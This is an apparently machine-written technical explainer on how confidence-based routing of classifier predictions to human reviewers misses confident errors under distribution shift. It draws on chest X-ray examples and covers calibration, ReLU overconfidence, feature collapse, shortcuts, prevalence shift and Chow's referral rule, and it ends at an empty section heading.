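# Confident errors that confidence-based routing never sends to a human reviewer

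## How confidence-based routing works and what a silent failure is

Confidence-based routing divides work between a machine-learning classifier and human reviewers. The classifier assigns each incoming case to a category and attaches a confidence score, which is meant to express how likely the assignment is to be right. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system acts on the prediction without review; otherwise, a person decides. Researchers usually call the technique selective classification, or classification with a reject option, and trace it to a referral rule that C. K. Chow developed for character recognition in 1957. Many examples come from medicine because a doctor is available to take the referred cases.

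A wrong prediction with a confidence score above the threshold takes effect without human review. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) define such a prediction as a silent failure in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Almost any classifier produces some silent failures. Their number becomes a serious concern under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data, because errors can then become more common while confidence scores stay high.

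### One X-ray from input to decision

Take a neural network that reads chest X-rays and chooses among three labels: no finding, pneumonia, and pleural effusion (excess fluid around the lungs). For each film it computes one raw number per label, called a logit. Suppose the logits for one film are 1.0, 2.0 and 4.0. Logits have no fixed scale, so the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

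$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$. The three probabilities are 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844. The predicted label is the one with the largest probability, effusion, and that probability, 0.844, is the usual confidence score. Other scores, such as the gap between the two highest logits or the agreement among several separately trained networks, can be used without changing the rest of the procedure.

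With a threshold of 0.8, the system reports an effusion without review, but with a threshold of 0.9 it sends the film to a radiologist. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, describe how an operator typically chooses the threshold. The operator runs the finished classifier on a small labelled set, notes each score and whether the prediction was right, and picks the threshold that meets a target such as "automate 80% of cases" or "allow at most 5% errors among the automated ones". Once the threshold is in use, the automation and error rates measured on the labelled set carry over only to cases that resemble that set.

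A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives an example in which routing catches an error. A patient has an effusion, but the model returns "negative" with a confidence of 0.7. Because the threshold is 0.8, the film goes to a doctor. The post also explains how a mistake like this can get a higher score. Doctors often treat an effusion by inserting a chest drain, so drains and effusions often appear together in the training images, and a network can learn to detect the drain instead. It then returns "negative" for a patient whose effusion hasn't been treated yet, when the diagnosis matters most. If the score on that film were 0.9, it would not be sent to a doctor, and the error would be a silent failure. The researchers tested two common confidence scores on groups of cases where such a shortcut gives the wrong answer, and both scores were disproportionately high on the wrong predictions. In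 one task, classifying hair colour in photographs of faces, raising the threshold lowered accuracy in the group where the model did worst.

### Coverage, risk and the curve that joins them

Two quantities describe a routing system at a given threshold $\tau$. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides without referral. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases. For $N$ cases with confidence scores $g(x_i)$, and with $e_i$ equal to 1 when prediction $i$ is wrong and 0 when it is right:

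$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]$$

$$\text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i \, \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores carry any information, lowers selective risk too. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve (AURC) is selective risk averaged over all coverage levels, and lower is better.

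In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) recommended AURC as the field's main yardstick because a system can avoid silent failures either by making fewer errors or by giving its errors low scores, and AURC reflects both. Two years later Traub and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, found that AURC gives too much weight to errors near the top of the confidence ranking. Such an error stays among the accepted cases at almost every coverage level, and it counts heavily when few cases are accepted. In a ranking of 10,000 cases, an error in tenth place adds about ten times as much to AURC as an error in five-thousandth place. Traub and colleagues proposed dividing the number of silent failures by all cases, including the referred ones, before averaging. On that measure the tenth-place error counts only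 about twice as much. AURC is still the most common summary figure, but the change altered the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets, so small differences in AURC between two methods deserve some suspicion.

Failure detection means ordering predictions so that wrong ones can be separated from right ones without knowing the true labels. AUROC measures only the quality of this ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC does not depend on how many errors there are, so a poor classifier can score well if its errors tend to have lower confidence scores than its right predictions.

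*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with a perfect ordering, which ranks every right prediction above every wrong one. If the classifier's overall accuracy is $a$ and coverage is $c$, the accuracy of the automated cases under perfect ordering is 1 when $c \le a$ and $a/c$ when $c > a$. A classifier with 95% accuracy could therefore automate 80% of its cases with no silent failures if its ordering were perfect. Real systems fall short, partly because some cases are inherently ambiguous and partly because their scores put cases in the wrong order.

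### Calibration, and why it does not settle the matter

Much of the work on confidence scores aims at a different property. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with its observed accuracy, so that predictions made at 90% are right 90% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

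where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The usual measure of departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence (Guo and colleagues used 15), takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

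$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Guo and colleagues found that neural networks of the time were often badly calibrated, typically with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10%, and that large networks tended to be overconfident. After a network has learned to classify nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence, and a larger network has more capacity to do so.

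Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With $T = 2$, the film from the earlier example keeps its label, effusion, but the confidence drops from 0.844 to 0.629. The operator chooses the $T$ that makes the true labels in held-out data most probable. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Accuracy stayed the same, because dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest.

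Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property, and they trace the idea to a statistical test that Cox published in 1958. They also point out that if the held-out set contains no errors, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which pushes every confidence score to 1. A small set can be free of errors by luck, and the procedure then makes overconfidence worse. One simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

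None of this removes silent failures. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 5% of the predictions it makes at 95% confidence are wrong, so if 8,000 such predictions are automated, 400 will be silent failures. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) notes that a model which always returns the average rate is calibrated. So if 5% of patients in a screening programme have the disease, a classifier that answers "healthy, 95%" for everyone has an ECE of zero. With a threshold of 0.9, it automates every case, and every sick patient is a silent failure.

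Conversely, a poorly calibrated classifier can still route errors well. Suppose a classifier gives all its correct predictions a confidence of 0.52 and all its wrong ones 0.51. Its calibration is very poor, but a threshold between the two values refers every error and nothing else. Calibration concerns whether confidence matches accuracy on average across a group of predictions, while routing depends on whether errors get lower confidence than correct predictions. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) therefore treat the two as separate problems in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*.

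Jaeger and colleagues go further and argue that routing doesn't need calibration, because an operator can set the threshold from labelled validation data without reading the scores as probabilities. They are right when the operator has such data. But an operator who writes "automate above 95%" into a policy without it is treating the score as a probability, and a miscalibrated model will then do harm.

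With two classes, temperature scaling cannot improve the order in which cases are ranked, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by $T$ preserves their order. More generally, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores also keeps the same set of automated cases at a given coverage. With three or more classes, the order can change slightly. A film with logits 10, 9 and 0 has a confidence of 0.73, and one with logits 10, 8 and 8 has 0.79. At $T = 4$ the scores become 0.54 and 0.45, so the first film now ranks higher. This may partly explain why studies have reached conflicting results. Rabanser and Papernot cite one group that found calibration can harm referral decisions and another that found temperature scaling can help them. They conclude that such rescaling rarely changes the ranking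 much, and that a real improvement needs a score that draws on additional information.

Guo and colleagues state that their method assumes the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. The temperature is one number applied to every case, so it cannot lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs without also lowering it on familiar ones.

### Four ways the data can change

The joint distribution of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$ factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$ and $p(x,y) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. *Adaptive Domain Generalization for Digital Pathology Images* (2023) describes the standard kinds of distribution shift as changes in one of these factors while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

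In the most familiar kind of distribution shift, called covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes but the relation $p(y \mid x)$ does not. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives scanners from different manufacturers as a common cause. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner that produces images with a different contrast, a radiologist would still reach the same diagnosis, but a network trained on the old scanner's images may not.

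Prevalence shift is a change in how common each label is, $p(y)$, without a change in how sick or healthy patients look. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that disease frequency varies over time and between regions. Training sets also often contain a far higher proportion of sick patients than a clinic sees. Suppose half the training images showed disease, and the model correctly learned to give a certain kind of film a 95% chance of disease, or odds of 19 to 1. In a clinic where only 5% of patients are sick, the true odds for that film are 1 to 1, so the model still returns 95% but is right only half the time.

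Third, the correct label for a given input can change, so that $p(y \mid x)$ moves while the inputs stay the same, which is called concept shift. In medicine it can follow from a new definition of a disease or a new labelling policy, which *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls annotation shift. In one of their datasets, Bungert and colleagues counted a lung nodule as malignant if four raters gave it an average of more than 2 on a five-point scale. A hospital that used a threshold of 3 would label some of the same scans differently, but the logits and confidence scores for those scans would not change. No score computed from the input alone can detect this kind of shift.

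Finally, some cases may belong to none of the classes in the training set. If a network was trained in 2019 to sort chest X-rays into healthy lungs and the specific lung infections then known, every prediction it makes for a COVID-19 patient is wrong. Whether a new disease counts as a new class depends on the labels, however. A network that only detects whether pneumonia is present can still classify COVID-19 pneumonia correctly, because the disease is an unfamiliar variety of an existing class.

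Researchers use the terms for these shifts inconsistently. Liang and colleagues use "label shift" to mean unseen classes, while other authors use it to mean changed prevalence. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* classifies a new pandemic disease as covariate shift. Real changes also combine different types of shift. For example, a second hospital is likely to have both different scanners and different patients.

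### A worked example with 10,000 cases

The invented figures below show how a shift can damage a routing system with little outward sign. The threshold does not change.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All errors | 500 | 1,500 |
| Automated cases | 8,000 | 7,500 |
| Errors among automated cases (silent failures) | 80 | 900 |
| Referred cases | 2,000 | 2,500 |
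| Errors among referred cases | 420 | 600 |
| Coverage | 80% | 75% |
| Selective risk | 1% | 12% |
| Silent failures as a share of all cases | 0.8% | 9% |
| Share of all errors that escape review | 16% | 60% |
| Error rate in the review queue | 21% | 24% |

Errors have tripled, and silent failures have increased more than elevenfold. Of the 1,000 additional errors, 820 were among the automated cases and only 180 in the queue. The classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but the worse confidence score accounts for more of the damage. If the score ranked every correct prediction above every error, neither column would have silent failures, because coverage is below accuracy in both. AUROC, calculated from this one threshold with ties counted as half, falls from 0.84 to 0.59, which is not far above chance.

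Reviewers see only mild changes. Their queue has grown by a quarter, which they would notice but a busy month might explain. A reviewer who checks 100 referred cases finds about 24 errors, up from 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparing the full queues from before and after would be barely enough to establish that the error rate had risen, and the rise is only three percentage points.

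The queue looks normal because the confidence ranking has failed. If the classifier had made the same 1,500 errors but the confidence score had still worked as well as before, it would have referred 84% of wrong predictions and about 17% of right ones. The queue would have held about 2,670 cases, nearly half of them wrong, and reviewers would have reported the problem within days. About 240 errors would still have missed review, instead of 900.

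The operator knows little more than the reviewers. The operator can get coverage from the system's logs, but selective risk, AURC and ECE all require the true labels of automated cases, which nobody collects in normal operation. Unless someone checks a sample of those cases, no one in the organisation will know the 12% figure in the table.

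## Why a model can be sure and wrong on unfamiliar data

The example with 10,000 cases assumed that confidence stops separating errors from correct predictions once the data change. Researchers have found that this can happen because of the shape of the function a network computes, the features it extracts from an image, or merely a change in how many patients are sick.

### ReLU networks far from their training data

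Many image classifiers are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Any given image therefore turns some units on and leaves the others off. For all images that produce the same on/off pattern, the network computes each label's score with one linear formula, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The network thus divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own set of formulas.

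Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what this implies for extreme inputs. Take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them for good. There, the logit for label $k$ is

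$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ holds that region's weights for the label and $a_k$ is a constant. As $\alpha$ grows, the constants stop mattering and the gaps between the logits widen in proportion to $\alpha$. If $k^*$ is the label with the steepest slope, its softmax probability is

$$p_{k^*} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{-\alpha\,(v_{k^*} - v_l)\cdot x \,+\, a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

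Every exponent goes to minus infinity, so the sum approaches 0 and the confidence approaches 1. This happens in almost every direction unless two labels have identical weights in the same region, which is very unlikely in a trained network.

A classifier with one input and two labels shows the effect. Let the logits be $2x$ and 0, and suppose that all the training examples lay between −1 and 1. At $x = 1$, the edge of the training data, the confidence is 0.88. At $x = 3$ it is 0.998, although no training example was near 3. Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem, because with $T = 2$ the confidence still reaches 0.998 at $x = 6$. A referral threshold doesn't catch these inputs either, because their confidence is higher than that of the familiar ones.

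Training data determine where the boundaries between regions fall, but no data lie further out to create new ones. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) states that the outermost regions extend indefinitely and that the network applies the same operation there as on familiar inputs. Other designs, such as radial basis function networks, avoid this. Their outputs fade with distance from the training examples, and Hein and colleagues proved that the class probabilities become nearly equal far away.

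The theorem has limited direct bearing on photographs and X-rays, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values have a maximum. When they scaled up random noise, their network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) typically reached 99.9% confidence at about eight times the original values, which are too large for a valid image. The effect was milder on valid but unfamiliar images. The network's average confidence was 0.95 on its own test photographs, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.76 on objects from CIFAR-100. The last two figures are still much too high, because none of the network's ten labels was correct for those images.

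The researchers also tried training networks to give equal probabilities on noise images. Average confidence on noise dropped from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest possible value with ten labels, but on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 0.76. The training did little to lower confidence on unfamiliar photographs that resemble familiar ones. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) still uses these training methods as baselines.

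### Training that keeps raising confidence

The theorem shows that confidence climbs far from the data, but how steeply it climbs depends on training. The usual training loss for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label. It is 0.105 at a probability of 0.9, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999, so raising confidence still lowers the loss after a network has learned the right labels. Doubling the weights in the last layer, for instance, lowers the loss on every correctly classified example without changing any predicted label. In the one-input example, this changes the logit to $4x$ and raises confidence at $x = 3$ from 0.998 to 0.999994.

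In 2017, Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Late in training, the loss on test images rose while the error rate on the same images fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who chose the most accurate version would therefore have chosen one with less reliable probabilities. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, counteracts this. In their experiments, calibration kept improving as they increased the penalty well beyond the level that was best for accuracy.

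Newer networks don't all behave like those of 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that in some later model families, calibration worsened so slowly under distribution shift that the loss of accuracy probably mattered more. But very high confidence scores are still common. In *ADS-C* (2026), a classifier's median confidence on CIFAR-10 exceeded 0.99999. Such confidence may be appropriate on familiar images, since a model that is nearly always right about them should be nearly certain.

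Inflated scores do the most harm when an operator picks a round-number threshold without labelled data. In a two-class model, a confidence of 0.99999 corresponds to a gap of about 11.5 between the logits. If a shift in the data halves that gap, the network has lost much of its evidence, but its confidence is still 0.997, above a threshold of 0.95.

### Feature collapse

An unfamiliar input can also get a high confidence score because, by the last layer, the network has discarded the information that made it unfamiliar. A deep network turns an input into a list of numbers, its features, and computes the logits from those alone. Suppose an input has two measurements and the network's only feature is the first. The inputs (3, 0) and (3, 100) then get the same logits, even if the second measurement never rose above 1 in training. They therefore get the same confidence, and adjusting the logits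 can't separate them.

This is feature collapse. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) illustrated it in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* with two clusters of points on a plane. They placed a grid of unrelated points around the clusters and tracked where a trained network moved them. An unconstrained network squeezed the plane almost onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one. The network could still separate the two classes by their position along the line.

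Some networks end in a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. This layer should be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, but it measures distance between the features the network computes. It can therefore be confident about an unfamiliar input whose features resemble those of the training examples. The training objective encourages this feature collapse, because once the model fits the data well, the objective's remaining term falls as the features become more alike.

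They then tested whether the uncertainty scores could separate CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers. One unconstrained model had an AUROC of 0.498, about what chance would give, even though it classified 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. With a constraint against collapse, the same type of output layer reached 0.959. The constrained version also used a different network architecture, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement. A second method improved less, from 0.876 to 0.958.

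The constraint limits how much the network may shrink or stretch distances. For any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ with features $f(x_1)$ and $f(x_2)$,

$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; d\bigl(f(x_1), f(x_2)\bigr) \;\le\; K_U\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

where $d$ is a distance and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. The left-hand side prevents different inputs from merging. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) points out that the usual way of imposing the constraint doesn't guarantee it in the architectures people actually use. The paper offers a weaker explanation for the method's success, namely that under mild conditions the layers preserve distances between blurred versions of the images.

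Ordinary testing can miss feature collapse. In *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), networks with collapse performed as well as those without it on a small test problem. Silent failures can also occur without collapse. In *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022) could often recognise unfamiliar CT scans from the network's features when its outputs looked normal. Collapse can also be partial. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found that when images degraded, the features of satellite-image models moved less than those of general image models but lost just as much useful information.

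### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but predicts it differently, or not at all, in use. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalises this by splitting the input into a core part $x^c$ and a spurious part $x^s$. Between training and use, $p(x^c \mid y)$ stays the same while $p(x^s \mid y)$ changes. A network may rely heavily on the spurious part if it is easier to learn. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) links this reliance to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to favour simple patterns.

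The chest drain described earlier is a shortcut of this kind, and Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, measured how badly it can mislead a model. They trained a network to detect pneumothorax, air around the lung that doctors often treat with a drain. They built the training data so that 75% of the films with pneumothorax showed a drain and 75% of the others did not. They tested the network on two groups of films. In the first, the shortcut gave the right answer because the patients with pneumothorax had drains and the others didn't. The second group reversed this pattern.

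AUROC is the probability that a random sick patient's film gets a higher disease score than a random healthy patient's. It was 0.995 where the shortcut helped and 0.23 where it misled. Because 0.23 is far below chance, the network usually ranked a healthy patient with a drain above a sick patient without one. The test set had only 100 films, but ten training runs gave similar results. A larger model pretrained on medical images also scored films with drains too high and films without them too low. When a sick patient has no drain, a score that is too low means the model is too confident that the patient is healthy.

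The network still contained the information needed for a better answer. Kina and Petersen adjusted the scores separately for films with and without drains, and AUROC became 0.73 in both groups. This method works only if someone knows about the shortcut and can record whether it is present in each new film.

In practice the cue may be much harder to name. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) used heat maps to examine a network trained on CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from one hospital system. The heat maps for pneumothorax were concentrated on the upper right lung, which fitted the pattern of treated cases in CheXpert but not the patients in MIMIC-CXR, another collection. Heat maps are only suggestive evidence, since they show where a network is sensitive but not what it has detected. Researchers have also found shortcuts in X-ray models for COVID-19.

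Shortcuts are especially troublesome for routing because nothing in the image has to look odd. Drains and healthy lungs are both familiar, and only their combination has become more common. The drain provides strong evidence for the wrong label, so the logits move apart just as they would for a correct prediction.

### When only the prevalence changes

Kina and Petersen attribute the drain result to prevalence. In their training data, pneumothorax was much more common in films with drains than in films without them, so a network that fits those data well has to learn a different starting probability for each group. The starting probability can also be wrong for an entire hospital, even when the network uses no shortcut.

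Bayes' rule in its odds form gives the size of the error, and explains the earlier example of a 95% score that was right only half the time. The odds that a patient is sick after a result are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which says how many times more common the result is among sick patients than among healthy ones:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{odds before}$$

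If a classifier detects 95% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of healthy ones (its specificity), a "disease" result is 19 times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. When half the patients are sick, this likelihood ratio raises the odds of disease from 1:1 to 19:1, so a stated confidence of 95% is calibrated. When only 5% are sick, it raises the odds from 1:19 to 1:1, so a patient with a "disease" result has only a 50% chance of being sick.

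| Among 10,000 patients | 50% sick | 5% sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 5,000 | 500 |
| Correct "disease" results | 4,750 | 475 |
| Wrong "disease" results | 250 | 475 |
| Share of "disease" results that are right | 95% | 50% |
| Share of "healthy" results that are right | 95% | 99.7% |
| Share of all results that are right | 95% | 95% |

Overall accuracy is the same in both columns, so an audit that reported only accuracy would not reveal the problem. The errors are now concentrated in the "disease" results, half of which are false alarms. Higher prevalence shifts errors to the "healthy" results instead. If 80% of patients are sick, as might happen in a clinic during an epidemic, about 17% of the "healthy, 95%" results are wrong.

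*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical image classification tasks and found that changes in prevalence caused both poor calibration and poorly placed decision thresholds. In its example, a classifier has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. When 10 of 100 patients are sick, only 8 of its 17 positive results are right. If half the patients were sick, 8 of every 9 positive results would be right.

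This is also the easiest of the problems to repair. If $r$ is the disease score, $\pi$ the old prevalence and $\pi'$ the new one, the corrected score is

$$r' = \frac{\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\, r}{\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\, r + \frac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}\,(1-r)}$$

For $r = 0.95$, $\pi = 0.5$ and $\pi' = 0.05$, the corrected probability is exactly 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, the uncorrected system in the right-hand column automates every case and has 500 silent failures. After the correction, it sends the 950 "disease" results to a human reviewer. These contain 475 of the errors, so 25 silent failures remain. The correction requires a good estimate of the new prevalence, and sick and healthy patients must look the same as before. A new scanner or a new strain of a disease would break the second assumption.

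### Why confidence often does fall

Despite these mechanisms, softmax confidence can help identify unfamiliar data. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) notes that when researchers mixed familiar and unfamiliar images and used low confidence to pick out the unfamiliar ones, AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. Methods designed for the purpose typically added only 0.01 to 0.05. Many researchers have nonetheless written as though softmax confidence were worthless on unfamiliar data. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects their statements, including a 2016 warning by Gal and Ghahramani that softmax output is "often erroneously interpreted as model confidence".

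Their explanation starts in the last layer. The features of an image form a vector $z$, each label has a weight vector, and the logit is large when $z$ is long and points in nearly the same direction as the label's vector. The length reflects how strongly the image shows features that distinguish the classes. The angle $\theta$ between $z$ and the nearest label vector reflects how familiar their combination is. Trained networks tend to spread the label vectors evenly, and for $K$ labels Pearce and colleagues simplify the confidence to

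$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,\exp\!\left[-\lVert z \rVert \left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\right)\right]}$$

With ten labels, a feature vector with length 10 and $\cos\theta = 0.9$ gives a confidence of 0.9996. An unfamiliar image seldom contains the distinguishing features at full strength or in the usual combination. With length 5 and $\cos\theta = 0.5$, the confidence is 0.70, and the case goes to a reviewer.

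Pearce and colleagues tested both parts of this account. They trained a network on handwritten digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, then gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence all somewhat resembled digits. In another experiment, they fixed the label vectors in various arrangements before training the rest of the network. The network reached about 99.5% accuracy with every arrangement, but confidence separated digits from pictures of clothing well only when the vectors were evenly spread or free to adjust during training.

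The formula is also consistent with the ReLU theorem. Tripling the length of the unfamiliar vector from 5 to 15 without changing its direction raises confidence from 0.70 to 0.999. Pearce and colleagues argue that one-dimensional examples, like the logit $2x$ above, are misleading because a single number has no features to extract, and the obvious way for it to be unfamiliar is to be very large. Images, by contrast, have thousands of dimensions and limited pixel values.

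They also estimated how much each cause contributed to the remaining failures, using a standard network trained on each of five image collections and tested against the other four. Average AUROC was 0.884, which is 0.116 short of a perfect score. They attributed 0.042 of that shortfall to features in regions where confidence is too high (the extrapolation Hein and colleagues described) and 0.074 to overlap between familiar and unfamiliar features (feature collapse). This split is approximate because it depends on how well their statistical model described the familiar features. With a network pretrained on a large, varied set of photographs and then adapted to each task, average AUROC rose to 0.995. But those tests involved distinguishing such things as pets, flowers and satellite images, and a change of hospital is far subtler.

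Many errors can go unreviewed even when the AUROC looks respectable. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, confidence separated CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.85. But a threshold that accepted 95% of the photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers, each of which the network had given a label such as "ship" or "frog".

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) object that even when confidence falls, the fall isn't dependable. Several networks trained on the same data gave the same unfamiliar input low, high or intermediate uncertainty. They also added ambiguous handwritten digits, about which a good model should be unsure, to a training set. Softmax uncertainty then covered the same range on pictures of clothing as on the digits, so it no longer separated clothing from digits. Pearce and colleagues had used collections with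 few ambiguous images and say that their findings may not extend to other kinds of unfamiliar data. Medical images are often ambiguous, so the less favourable result from the digit experiment is more relevant to a hospital.

Whether a model's confidence falls when the data changes depends mainly on how the change affects the features. Confidence usually drops if the change weakens the evidence for every label or combines features in unusual ways, as when a digit classifier receives a picture of a shoe. Broad pretraining makes this drop more likely because the network keeps more of the information that distinguishes unfamiliar inputs. Confidence stays high if the changed image contains strong evidence for a wrong label, as a chest drain can be. A change in prevalence or in the labelling rule doesn't alter the individual image, so its confidence score stays the same.

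A person can't reliably predict from looking at images how well calibrated a model will be on them. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* compared films showing only the conditions under study with films that also showed other diseases. In most settings, the models were worse calibrated on the simpler films, which a person might expect to be easier. The training films had usually shown several diseases at once, so the simpler films were less familiar to these models.

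## What the mathematics of referral guarantees when the data change

Confidence can stay high on changed data, so an operator might want a mathematical guarantee instead. Several exist, but each assumes some link between the new cases and the old ones.

### Chow's rule

In 1970 Chow published the referral rule that now bears his name. Suppose a wrong automatic decision costs 1, a referral costs $d$, and the reviewer is always right. Let $\eta_k(x)$ be the true probability that case $x$ has label $k$. Acting on label $k$ then costs $1-\eta_k(x)$ on average, so the cheapest label to act on is the most probable one. Referral is cheaper still when

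$$1-\max_k \eta_k(x) > d, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \max_k \eta_k(x) < 1-d$$

If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of 0.1, the confidence threshold is 0.9. The film with a confidence of 0.844 goes to the radiologist, because acting on the model's prediction would lose 0.156 on average and referring the film loses 0.1. No other rule can have a lower average loss, since this one picks the action with the lower expected loss for every case.

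The argument assumes the true probabilities, but a real system has only its softmax scores. An inaccurate score still leads to the right action if it falls on the same side of $1-d$ as the true probability. If it falls on the other side, the system takes the action with the higher expected loss. In the earlier prevalence example, half of the 950 "disease" results were wrong despite a stated confidence of 95%. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and $d = 0.1$, acting on all 950 results gives a loss of 475, while referring them gives a loss of 95. The rule is optimal for the probabilities the system states, but here its loss exceeds that of referral by the equivalent of 380 errors.

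### When the reviewer can also be wrong

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, dropped the assumption of a perfect reviewer. They studied cascades, in which a small model passes difficult cases to a larger one, but the same formula applies when a person takes the referred cases. If referral costs $c$, the best rule refers a case when

$$P(\text{reviewer right} \mid x) - P(\text{model right} \mid x) > c$$

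With a perfect reviewer, the first term, the reviewer's chance of being right, is 1, and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. Confidence estimates only the second term, the model's chance of being right. That is enough if ranking cases by the model's chance of error also ranks them by the gain from review, as happens when the reviewer is equally reliable on every case. Suppose instead that the model has a 60% chance of being right about a blurred film and an 80% chance on a sharp one, while a radiologist has a 60% chance on the blurred film and 99% on the sharp one. Confidence-based routing refers the blurred film first, although review gains nothing there and would gain 19 percentage points on the sharp one.

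Jitkrittum and colleagues tested confidence-based referral in three situations where it should do badly. In one, the larger model was a specialist, trained on all the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, but on only 2% or 4% of the other images. Confidence-based referral performed worse than rules that accounted for the specialist's strengths. When the larger model had trained on everything, it did about as well as the alternatives. In another situation, the researchers gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the classes in CIFAR-100, and confidence-based referral sent the larger model cases that neither model could get right.

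The third experiment involved a distribution shift, in which some classes had 500 training images and the others only 50, but all were equally common in the test. The larger network coped better with the classes that were rare in training. A small network was trained to predict from the first model's probabilities whether the second model would correct an error. It learned this difference and routed cases better than confidence did. Training such a network requires labelled cases that both deciders have answered, so a hospital would need its radiologists to read some films that the system would normally handle without them. Even a small network of this kind overfitted in one of the dog experiments.

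### Guarantees from a calibration set

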